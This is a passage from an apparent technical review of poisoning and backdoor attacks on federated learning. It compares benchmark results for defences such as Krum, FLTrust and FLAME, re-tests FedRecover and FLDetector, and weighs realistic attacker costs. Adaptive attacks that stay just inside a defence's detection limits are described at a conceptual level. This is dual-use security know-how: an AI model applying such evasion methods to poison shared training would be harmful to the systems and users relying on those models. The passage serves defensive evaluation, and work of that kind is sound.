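| None | 98% | 93% | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 62% | 72% | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 66% | 49% | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 71% | 44% | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 69% | 44% | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang's attack | 72% | 50% | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | 89% | 31% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
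| Min-Sum | 89% | 25% | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 96% | 91% | 93.7% | 65.5% |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise and Fang's attack did the most damage, and A Little Is Enough did almost none. The tables don't show the spread between repeated runs, so the 0.2-point gap between the first two means little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise, sign flipping and Fang's attack are the most effective untargeted attacks overall. On MNIST, however, only mimic did less damage than noise.

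### Why crude noise ranks so high

The result for noise is surprising. Fang and colleagues found random updates almost harmless in the tests described earlier, and Zhang and colleagues themselves write that robust rules such as Krum and the median stop them.

Their first explanation is that honest updates come to resemble a normal distribution as training converges, which makes the noise harder to identify. That could explain why a defence accepts the noise, but not why the noise does harm, since noise no larger than the honest updates mostly cancels out. The second explanation, which is more convincing, is that large noise overwhelms defences that look for outliers without using a robust statistic such as the median.

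If so, the ranking depends heavily on averaging. In an invented example, noise reduces 6 of 17 rules to guessing (10% accuracy) and leaves the other 11 at 75%, for an average of 52%. A disguised attack that lowers every rule's accuracy by ten points, from 75% to 65%, leaves an average of 65%. Noise ranks as the stronger attack, although the disguised attack does more damage to 11 of the 17 rules.

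The results for single defences fit this account in at least one setting, CIFAR-10 with FedOpt and IID data. Noise reduced the average accuracy across defences in that setting by about 20 points, from between 74% and 75% to 53.8%. But six defences (Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, FLTrust, DnC and FLAME) lost little accuracy when results were averaged over all the untargeted attacks. Their averages were at most 1.3 points below their accuracy under data poisoning, which barely affects ordinary accuracy in this setting. Even if noise alone caused that gap in the averages, it lowered the accuracy of each of the six by at most about 12 points. The other defences must then have lost nearly 30 points on average.

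Bucketing was one of the weakest defences in this setting, with an average of 54.3%. It averages small groups of updates and then applies Krum to the group averages, so one noisy update distorts its group's average. With 20 clients grouped in pairs, Krum has ten inputs, and bucketing tolerates at most three compromised clients under the condition Zhang and colleagues list for it.

Averaging over weak defences cannot fully explain the ranking, though, because the MNIST test included the same defences and noise came second to last there. The ranking also depends on how well the disguised attacks do. Min-Sum left accuracy at 89% on MNIST with IID data and at 25% with non-IID data, because its permitted distance grows with the spread of the honest updates. Noise large enough to dominate the average does not depend on that spread.

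On CIFAR-10, some of the competing attacks were also weak. Zhang and colleagues ran A Little Is Enough without tuning its shift $z$. If a fifth of the clients are compromised, the published formula gives a $z$ of about 0.25 for the 50 clients on MNIST and only 0.16 for the 20 on CIFAR-10, whereas Baruch and colleagues used $z = 1$. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well a tuned version of the attack would perform.

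Noise is still useful as a minimum test, but withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness. A table of every attack against every defence would be more informative than the averages, because readers could look up the most damaging attack on each defence.

### How the defences compared

The next table gives FLPoison's averages for the plain mean and eight of the defences. The accuracy columns, where higher is better, cover the untargeted attacks. The success columns, where lower is better, cover the seven attacks that use poisoned data.

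| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
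| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

The accuracy figures seem to include the run without an attack, which makes every defence look slightly better. On MNIST with FedSGD and IID data, the averages over attacks and over defences agree (both are 77.9%) only if that run is included.

FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks on both datasets. It requires the server to have its own clean data, which in this benchmark came from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC, which needs no such data, came second. On CIFAR-10, however, data-poisoning attacks succeeded 46% of the time against FLTrust, compared with 9% against Krum and Multi-Krum.

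On MNIST, the plain mean kept more accuracy than 6 of the 17 defences, including Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Several of the attacks were designed to exploit robust aggregation rules, so this result does not show that the plain mean is safe.

Against data poisoning, only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75 on the combined score described in the previous section, where 2 is ideal. Multi-Krum's score differed widely between the datasets, averaging about 1.65 on MNIST and 1.87 on CIFAR-10.

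All the defences did worse against untargeted attacks when the clients' data were non-IID. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, FLAME's average accuracy fell from 74.6% to 51.7% and DnC's from 75.2% to 52.3%, while FLTrust's fell only from 75.4% to 69.3%. The attacks caused only part of this drop, because accuracy without an attack, averaged over the defences, also fell from 74.7% to 63.0%, a decrease about half the size of FLAME's. Against data poisoning, the best scores fell from about 1.8 with IID data to 1.6 with non-IID.

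The training algorithm also mattered. Under Fang's attack, models trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data had 29% accuracy with FedSGD and 55% with FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues think that the extra local training in FedOpt makes honest updates more stable, so malicious ones stand out. The same extra training gives a backdoor attacker more time to train the model to give the wrong answer. Neurotoxin's success rate on MNIST with IID data rose from 15% with FedSGD to 75% with FedOpt.

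Zhang and colleagues mostly kept each method's original settings, which put methods with many settings at a disadvantage. Alternating minimisation succeeded 43% of the time on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. BadNets, which has few settings, was the most successful data-poisoning attack on both datasets, at 73% and 74%. The defence FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, failed to run on CIFAR-10. Conditions also differed slightly between defences, because some learned so slowly on non-IID data that they needed a different learning rate.

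FLTrust's 92% is therefore relative to the attacks tested. The version of Fang's attack that Zhang and colleagues describe was designed to get past Krum, but none of the 15 attacks was designed to get past FLTrust or FLAME, the two leading defences. This could account for part of their lead over Krum.

### BackFed and the weaknesses of published backdoor tests

BackFed, which Dao and colleagues released in July 2025, covers only backdoors but tests them under conditions closer to training on phones. On CIFAR-10, the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and the attacker controls 10% of all clients. The model first trains without an attack until it converges. Each defence then gets a warm-up period, followed by 300 rounds of attack and 300 rounds of recovery. The server has no clean data, which rules out FLTrust.

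The benchmark also includes datasets already divided by user, such as Reddit posts from 83,293 authors. Its code trains several clients in parallel and ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per round.

Dao and colleagues found mistakes in the published code of earlier attacks that made some of the attacks look stronger than they were. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had rescaled the image for the network, but a real attacker can change only the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises a small patch against the current global model, allowed input values from −2 to 2. They give the valid range as 0 to 1, and the attack became much less effective when they corrected the range. An error in the code for another attack, 3DFed, weakened DeepSight, the defence it was tested against.

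Some attacks, such as DBA and Neurotoxin, depended on the favourable conditions described earlier. In the abstract of a 2026 conference version, Dao and colleagues add that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a server could block them by enforcing a deadline. IBA, for instance, trains a separate network to generate its triggers and makes the compromised clients keep training until the triggers work well enough.

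The defences also did worse than their reputations suggest. The next table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 in the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the first column, compromised clients plant a fixed square whenever the server picks them. In the second, they attack in a single round with enlarged updates. The third column uses IBA's optimised triggers. The robust learning rate reverses the server's step for parameters where too few clients agree on the direction.

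| Aggregation rule | Fixed square, repeated | Fixed square, one enlarged attack | IBA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% | 100% |
| Norm bounding | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11% | 0% | 61% |

Whether Krum or norm bounding works better depends on whether the attackers act in one round or repeatedly. When they all enlarge their updates in one round, norm bounding shortens those updates to an ordinary length. Krum selects one of them, and Dao and colleagues think it does so because the enlarged updates are close to each other, though far from the honest ones. When the attack is repeated with updates of ordinary length, norm bounding has no effect, but Krum filters out most of the attack.

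The trimmed mean did worse than no defence against the repeated attack, but the backdoor faded after 20 rounds, compared with 263 for the plain mean. A higher server learning rate speeds up both learning and forgetting. Dao and colleagues fixed that rate at 0.1 for the defences that have one, so the rate, rather than the trimming, may explain some of the difference between rules.

Under the repeated attack, backdoor success against the robust learning rate reached 100% in at least one round, and the backdoor survived for 97 rounds after the attackers stopped, even though this rule appears to be the best defence in the table. On FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, the rule almost completely blocked every attack except IBA. However, a model trained with it and without any attack reached only 28% accuracy, compared with 75% for the plain mean, so the rule probably blocked backdoors by preventing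 the model from learning much at all.

The last column makes the aggregation rules look worse than they are, because IBA's triggers already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had poisoned anything. The triggers exploit features that an honestly trained model uses to recognise the target class, and no aggregation rule can remove those features by rejecting bad updates. Only the rise from 60% to 100% clearly results from poisoning.

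#### Two benchmarks disagree about FLAME

In FLPoison, FLAME was among the best defences against data poisoning, and attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it 18% of the time. In BackFed, the attack using the fixed square succeeded 84% of the time under FLAME, more often than with no defence. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious. In rounds with no attacker, it rejected 39% of the honest updates.

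FLPoison and BackFed differ in several ways that might explain FLAME's different results. FLAME compared 20 or 50 updates per round in FLPoison and 10 in BackFed. BackFed's attacks began only after the model had converged. Its compromised clients also held different data from one another, so their updates were less alike. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Full participation alone does not make FLAME effective, since it also failed in the language-model tests by Chen, Xu and colleagues, where all ten clients took part in every round.

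Multi-Krum did best among the detection methods on CIFAR-10. It caught 83% of the malicious updates and held the fixed-square attack to 12%. However, Dao and colleagues told it how many malicious updates each round contained, which a real server would not know. They write that it also kept edge-case attacks below 20%, but the figure in their table is 35%. On FEMNIST, it caught only 26% of the updates carrying the fixed square. DeepSight, which examines what each model has learned instead of measuring distances alone, caught 94% there, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10.

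The measured slowdown from a defence also depends on the benchmark. Krum took 0.44 seconds per round on FEMNIST, about a quarter longer than the plain mean's 0.35, whereas FLPoison reports slowdowns of 15 to 53 times for Krum and similar rules.

#### Advice on the server's settings

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Dao and colleagues recommend a server learning rate between 0.4 and 0.6. In a revised version, they recommend a low server learning rate and a large pool of sampled clients.

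The change probably reflects a different priority. A low rate makes sense for keeping a backdoor out, while an intermediate rate hedges against one already being in the model. Sampling more clients does not change the average share of attackers per round, but it makes rounds with a much higher share rarer. If 10% of a large population is compromised and the server picks ten clients, three or more of them will be malicious in 7% of rounds. If it picks 100, a round with 30 or more malicious clients will practically never occur. This matters most for rules that fail when attackers exceed a certain share of the clients in a round.

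### Training without a server

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network, and each client does its own aggregation. This produces many models instead of one, and no participant sees all the updates. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement with ordinary federated learning. It argues that removing the server does not make a model more robust, because every participant can attack as both trainer and aggregator, and can study its neighbours' models before attacking.

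*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against backdoors in networks where clients combine their models with those of their neighbours. By default, the network has 20 clients, each with ten neighbours, and three of the clients are compromised. In every round, an honest client averages its own model with the aggregate of its neighbours' models, giving the two equal weight.

Defences that worked with a server often failed without one. Bouchiha and colleagues ran Neurotoxin on a dataset of human movements recorded by phone sensors. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a filter called SPP kept the attack's success rate between 16% and 21%. Without one, the rate under SPP rose to nearly 100%, and Multi-Krum and FLAME also weakened. Bouchiha and colleagues say this happens because each client receives too few updates to identify unusual ones, and because its own model, which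 it uses as a reference, gradually absorbs the backdoor.

The uneven distribution of attackers adds to the problem. Only 15% of the clients are compromised, but in a random network with ten neighbours each, an honest client has a 12% chance of being linked to all three attackers. On average, attackers will therefore make up 30% of the neighbours of about two of the 17 honest clients. The benchmark reports attack success for the worst-affected honest client. This is a sensible measure of danger, but it exaggerates the gap with server-based learning, where there is only one model to measure.

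An attack's success also depends on the shape of the network. With no defence, Neurotoxin's peak success was 65% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each and 98% in a ring, where each client has only two. In the ring, one malicious neighbour supplies half of what an honest client receives, compared with a tenth in the other network. Yet with norm bounding, DeepSight or SPP, the ring recovered from the backdoor within 16 to 24 rounds, while networks with many shortcuts, where a backdoor spreads faster, did not. Only two defences, the older filter UBAR and Bouchiha and colleagues' own rule ABALANCE, suppressed the backdoor in all six networks.

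On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 68% of the time against every defence. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this more to the dataset than to the defences. Dao and colleagues' finding that IBA's triggers can work on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model supports this explanation. On a traffic-sign dataset with IID data, six of the 13 defences kept IBA's success rate below about 10%. This contradicts Bouchiha and colleagues' remark that all defences fail against stealthier attacks on harder tasks, since they count traffic signs among those tasks.

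Bouchiha and colleagues call IBA and A3FL adaptive because their triggers adjust to the current model, but neither attack adjusts to the defence. ABALANCE accepts a neighbour's model if it lies within a limit based on the typical distance between models. A compromised client that knows this rule and sees its neighbours' models could estimate the limit and send a model just inside it. Bouchiha and colleagues did not test such an attack, so ABALANCE's good results apply only to attacks that don't adapt to it.

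## Re-tests of published defences

A re-test checks whether one published defence's reported robustness holds when the data, training algorithm or attack changes, whereas a benchmark compares many defences under the same conditions. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers and re-tested FedRecover. In February 2025, Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences, listed six recurring faults and re-tested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover.

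### Six faults and how common they are

| Fault | Share of the 50 papers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% | Attacks do little damage on an easy task |
| IID data | about 50% | Malicious updates stand out |
| Slow training with FedSGD | about 40% | Attackers get more rounds to do damage |
| No cross-device test | 76% | Limits that appear only at scale stay hidden |
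| Only simple attacks | about 40% | The defence never meets a difficult opponent |
| No per-client results | 96% | The average hides clients that suffer most |

Some of these percentages are imprecise. According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but the table at the end lists just six such papers, or 12%. Khan and colleagues (2023) write that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, which is probably what the figure means. About a dozen papers in the table ran only simple attacks, such as random noise, sign flipping and label flipping. The share reaches 40% only if it includes papers that also ran a backdoor attack. The figures for IID data and FedSGD roughly match the table.

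The papers also date from 2016 to 2023, and some of the faults are visible only in hindsight. The 2017 paper that introduced Krum could not have tested it against Fang's attack (2019) or Min-Max (2021). It also dealt with distributed training in general, where IID data are a normal assumption. The percentages are a better measure of how much the published tests reveal about federated learning than of how careful the researchers were.

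### The trimmed mean on harder tasks

As described earlier, Fang's attack on the trimmed mean does far more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Khan and colleagues put the losses with FedAvg at less than 1% on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10, but the 2023 paper gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment:

| Dataset | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
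| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% | 32 |

The 50% figure is probably the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10, not the loss. The gap between the datasets is still large, and tests on MNIST alone would not have shown it.

Results also depend on the data split and the attack. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments described earlier, the trimmed mean lost 9 points under Fang's attack with the grouped split, but 35 under the stronger Dyn-Opt attack with the more realistic Dirichlet split.

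Some of these faults exaggerate the need for a defence rather than its strength, so a paper with several faults could err in either direction. With FedSGD, Fang's attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by 15 points, so the dataset is not robust under every training algorithm, and slow training can make a new defence look more necessary than it is. Small cross-silo tests with many compromised clients can also exaggerate the danger. In a much larger experiment on StackOverflow posts, a small share of compromised clients did no measurable harm, even when the server aggregated updates with the plain mean.

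Khan and colleagues also used the trimmed mean to show what overall accuracy leaves out. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, the attack reduced the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most clients was below 66%. They then made CIFAR-10 uneven by removing 90% of the images from every class except one, which left that class with 5,000 of the 9,500 training images.

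| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Uneven, no attack | Uneven, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 71% | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Average over the ten classes | 71% | 43% | 52% | 27% |
| The class left whole | 76% | 17% | 86% | 64% |

The model trained on uneven data lost less overall accuracy under attack (20 points) than the model trained on balanced data (28 points). But most of its remaining accuracy came from one common class, and its accuracy averaged over classes was only 27%.

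### FedRecover and the cost of repair

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. Once a detector has identified the malicious clients, the server could train a new model without them, but the honest clients would have to repeat all their work. FedRecover tries to spare them most of it. During the original training, the server stores every client's update $\Delta_k^t$ and every global model $w_t$. During recovery, it estimates what client $k$ would send for the recovered model $\tilde w_t$:

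$$\tilde\Delta_k^t = \Delta_k^t + H_k^t(\tilde w_t - w_t)$$

The matrix $H_k^t$ describes how the client's update changes as the model changes, and the server approximates its effect from the stored history. Clients train only in the first $T_w$ rounds, in every $T_c$-th round after that, in a few final rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal.

Khan and colleagues (2023) could not use the original FedRecover code, so they wrote their own version. It reproduced the published success on the easier datasets. After an attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92% to 80%, FedRecover restored it to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the recovered models fell 11 and 19 points short. Part of this shortfall comes from FedRecover's estimates, because it also lost 3 and 5 points on these datasets when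 there was no attack.

The 11-point shortfall on FEMNIST comes from a run with ten initial rounds of real training and a correction every ten rounds. With 20 initial rounds, the recovered model reached about 75%, 7 points short of the full 82%, and with a correction every three rounds it reached 81%. One could reasonably argue that the re-test used too few initial rounds and corrections.

But frequent corrections remove the reason for using FedRecover. With a correction every three rounds, clients do real training in about 85 of the 200 rounds, and an ordinary FedAvg run with only honest clients passes 81% accuracy in as many rounds. When Khan and colleagues limited real training to 40 rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% and training from scratch about 80%. This comparison is stronger evidence against FedRecover than the 11-point shortfall, because it doesn't depend on choosing unfavourable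 settings. FedRecover also needs about 200 gigabytes of storage for a small MNIST model trained with FedSGD.

Uneven data made the estimates worse. The next table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. A higher parameter value means more uneven data in Fang's split but less uneven data in the Dirichlet split.

| Split | No attack | Poisoned | After FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, 0.3 | 85.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
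| Fang, 0.7 | 85.2% | 61.1% | 72.6% |
| Fang, 1.0 | 84.6% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
| Dirichlet, 0.7 | 84.7% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Dirichlet, 0.3 | 85.0% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

In three of the five cases, the recovered model was slightly less accurate than the poisoned one.

All these results assume that the detector made no mistakes. In a further FEMNIST test, 60 of 300 clients were malicious, and any that the detector missed kept attacking during recovery. When the detector missed a tenth of the attackers and wrongly excluded a tenth of the honest clients, accuracy was 74%, only slightly below the result with perfect detection. When it misclassified half of each group, the recovered model had 59% accuracy, compared with 57% for the poisoned model. The original paper, *FedRecover* (2022), leaves attacks designed against the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery to future work.

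### FLDetector and an attack that follows its prediction

FLDetector, which removes the clients whose updates differ most from its predictions, could supply the list of malicious clients that FedRecover needs. The 2022 paper that introduced it reported accurate detection on three datasets, including FEMNIST. In the re-test, which used an attack not designed against it, FLDetector detected every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates differ more from one another on FEMNIST, so a malicious one can go undetected among them.

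This does not quite refute the original result, because the re-test added small amounts of noise to the images or labels to make the tasks harder and did not repeat the experiment on unaltered FEMNIST data. FLDetector also removed no honest clients on FEMNIST, so it never raised an alarm. It groups clients by how suspicious they look and presumably found only one group. The cause could be the spread of the honest updates, the added noise or a difference between the two implementations.

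Non-IID data also make attackers harder to find by other methods. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) scores clients by how much their updates contributed to a particular wrong answer. This score alone could not separate attackers from honest clients who held many examples of the attacker's target class, so the method needs a second score based on a different input.

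The adaptive attack described earlier shows that a compromised client can roughly estimate FLDetector's prediction and stay close to it. Honest clients send whatever their data produce, so some end up further from their predictions than the attackers do.

The next table shows the detector's errors against this attack with 20% of the clients compromised.

| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients removed, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients removed, FedAvg |
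|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST with FedSGD, FLDetector removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and kept all 20 attackers, so the attackers' share was 20% without FLDetector and 31% with it. With smaller shares of attackers, it caught all of them in two cases, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD (the paper's text mentions only one), but it also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients. The table does not show how much accuracy the model lost.

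### Adaptive attacks on training with privacy noise

A second example of adaptive testing comes from federated learning with local differential privacy, in which clients add random noise to what they send so that the server learns little about any single training example. A noise mechanism $M$ meets the standard with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example and any output $y$,

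$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') = y].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. The noise also spreads the honest updates out, which could give attackers more room.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests three such training methods with 20 clients and nearly IID data. The attackers train on a reversed loss, so each step makes the model worse. With no robust aggregation rule, two attackers were enough to ruin the model. In LDPSGD, where clients add noise to their gradients, the error rate rose from 5% to 89% on MNIST and from 22% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. Random guessing among the ten classes in each dataset gives 90%.

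Robust aggregation rules seemed to help a great deal. With three attackers on Fashion-MNIST, the error rate under the same attacks was 22% to 31% with Multi-Krum and 31% to 39% with the trimmed mean. On these results alone, a tester might have recommended Multi-Krum.

Wang, Tong and colleagues then adapted the attack to each rule. Against Multi-Krum, the attackers find the geometric median of the honest updates, the point with the smallest total distance to them. After every step of reversed training, they pull their update back until it is no further from that point than the nearest honest update. All the attackers can send the same update, which lowers their Krum distance scores further. Against the trimmed mean, they limit each parameter to the range of honest values that would survive trimming. With 17 honest clients and five values trimmed at each end, that range covers only the middle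 seven, so most honest values are more extreme than the malicious ones.

Three adapted attackers pushed the error rate above 60% under Multi-Krum. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate passed 50% on Fashion-MNIST and reached 90% on MNIST. The malicious values in the MNIST test always stayed in the middle of the honest range, but they were harmful because they all pushed the model in a direction chosen to increase its errors.

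Adaptation may not explain the whole difference. The original attack needs at most the number of clients and the attackers' own data, while the adapted one needs every honest client's update. Wang, Tong and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts these updates on the way to the server, which ordinary encryption should prevent. A fairer comparison would have given both attackers the same information.

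The main LDPSGD tests also used weak privacy protection, with $\varepsilon$ set to 13 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 85 for CIFAR-10. An $\varepsilon$ of 13 allows one example to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 440,000. Stronger privacy made the attacks easier. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, compromising 5% to 10% of the clients was highly effective even with a robust aggregation rule. Uneven data also weakened Multi-Krum, allowing two attackers to stop the model from learning. The trimmed mean did not show the same pattern and held up comparatively well on the most uneven data.

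*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) applied the same approach to backdoor defences, which it sorted into robust aggregation rules, outlier detectors, methods that remove a backdoor from the model, and combinations of these. It easily broke each existing defence it evaluated with an adaptive attack.

### How far three defences can stand for fifty

Khan and colleagues chose three defences: one that limits extreme values, one that expels clients and one that repairs the finished model. None of them uses clean data held by the server, so the results do not carry over to FLTrust and similar defences. The re-tests cover only untargeted model poisoning, mostly by an attacker who controls a fifth of the clients, and two of the researchers designed the Dyn-Opt attack themselves. The experiments show that each fault can change a conclusion, but not how many of the other 47 papers reached a wrong one.

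In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested several published defences against six attacks on non-IID data, using 30 clients and three tasks: recognising human activities, clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10. No defence was best in every test. DnC withstood untargeted attacks fairly well on the clothing task as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious, but it was still vulnerable to backdoors. SignGuard, which combines several filters, did not always beat the much older Krum, even against simple sign flipping.

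Centred clipping, the clearest failure, keeps a running average of past updates and shortens any new update too far from that average. The relocated orthogonal perturbation attack computes a similar average and adds a disturbance at right angles to it. Centred clipping failed completely against this attack on all three tasks. As with FLDetector, the attacker could work out what the defence would treat as normal.

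Mixing attacks exposed other failures. FreqFed, which groups updates by their low-frequency components and keeps the largest group, withstood Neurotoxin and inner-product manipulation separately but failed when half the attackers used each. Yue and colleagues therefore propose that the server run several defences in each round and choose the result with the lowest loss on 100 clean examples. This avoided the worst failures but took 1.33 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30 seconds for Krum. These tests also assumed a very strong attacker, with access to all client data and, in some runs, control of up to half the clients.

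### Whether practice has changed

Khan and colleagues report the same shares for datasets, IID data, FedSGD and simple attacks as the 2023 paper, so these shares provide little information about more recent work. In March 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues still criticised the field for relying on simple image datasets and FedSGD, but they based this on the review by Khan and colleagues and did not make a new count.

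Two papers from 2026 suggest partial improvement. *PCDM* (2026) presents a data-poisoning attack and tests it against seven defences with two ways of splitting the data, using the same splits and random seeds for every method compared. Its datasets still include MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) uses those two and CIFAR-10. It varies how uneven the data are and shows that its attack evades a published detector, MUD-HoG, but the model breaks down completely only when about 30% of the clients are malicious. Non-IID data seem to have become normal in such tests, while easy datasets and large shares of attackers remain common.

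Both of these papers propose attacks, which gives the researchers every reason to look for defences that fail. Whether researchers try to break their own defences is a harder test of practice. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises existing detectors for expelling honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together, so at least some defence papers now consider mixed attacks. Yue and colleagues built an attack, Trapsetter, that remained effective against their own hybrid defence and did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks. Bouchiha and colleagues did no such test of their ABALANCE rule in 2026.

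## Tests under the conditions of deployed systems

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker controls between 10% and 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues used this example to argue that researchers had been testing defences against attackers who were very unlikely to exist. In a study presented at a security conference in 2022, they compromised far fewer clients and concluded that federated learning among phones is highly robust, even with simple defences. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the result.

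### How many clients an attacker could compromise

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of clients to be compromised in data poisoning and at most 0.01% in model poisoning. They took these limits from surveys of deployed systems and from discussions at a Google workshop in 2020, so the limits are expert estimates, not measurements of real attacks.

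Their main argument is that these attacks are expensive. To alter updates, an attacker has to control the device. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to hide from antivirus software and from Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with such a network could instead use it to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients more easily, but would probably also control the server, a case that most research on poisoning excludes.

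The price of the phones alone gives a rough idea of what each share would cost.

| Clients in the system | Phones for 0.01% | Cost | Phones for 1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 10 million | $250 million |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| 34,000 | 3 | $75 | 340 | $8,500 |

Cost therefore limits the number of devices an attacker can control, and the attacker's share of clients depends on how many honest clients there are. A limit of 0.01% seems reasonable for Gboard but much too low for an app with 34,000 users, the size of the largest system in the 2022 study. The table leaves out the engineers' pay, which would probably be the main expense in attacking a small system.

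Shejwalkar and colleagues also combine the type of attack, access to the model and the ability to adapt during training into eight threat models, and keep only two. In one, the attacker poisons data once, before training, and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker controls devices, sees the current model whenever the server picks one of those devices, and adapts the updates they send. They reject the other six as contradictory or pointless. For example, an attacker who has broken into a device to read the model has no reason to poison only the data. The attacker also can't study the model by using the app, because the phone makes its predictions with a different model from the one in training.

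### What the plain mean withstood

Companies do not release the data from their own federated systems, so the study used three public datasets.

| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | Rounds | 0.01% of the clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |

FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, and Shejwalkar and colleagues split each person's data into ten to obtain more clients.

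On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the clients is a tenth of one client, and they do not explain how they simulated this. They may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%, in which case a run would contain 2.5 malicious updates on average. If they compromised one whole client, the actual share of compromised clients was 0.1% and a run would contain about 25 malicious updates. The results at 0.01% on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret without knowing which method they used. On Purchase, the number of malicious updates would differ by a factor of two between the methods.

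The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the plain mean lost. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction and its results section disagree.

| Dataset | Data poisoning, 0.1% compromised | Model poisoning, 0.01% compromised |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, introduction | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| FEMNIST, results section | about 5 | about 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Purchase | 0.1 | 9.0 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues left both sets of FEMNIST figures in the version accepted for the conference. The difference matters because they call the plain mean "highly robust", which might fit a loss of 2 points but not a loss of 10, or the 9 points lost on Purchase. All these losses are calculated from the best round of each run, and the losses in the final model can be much larger, as explained earlier.

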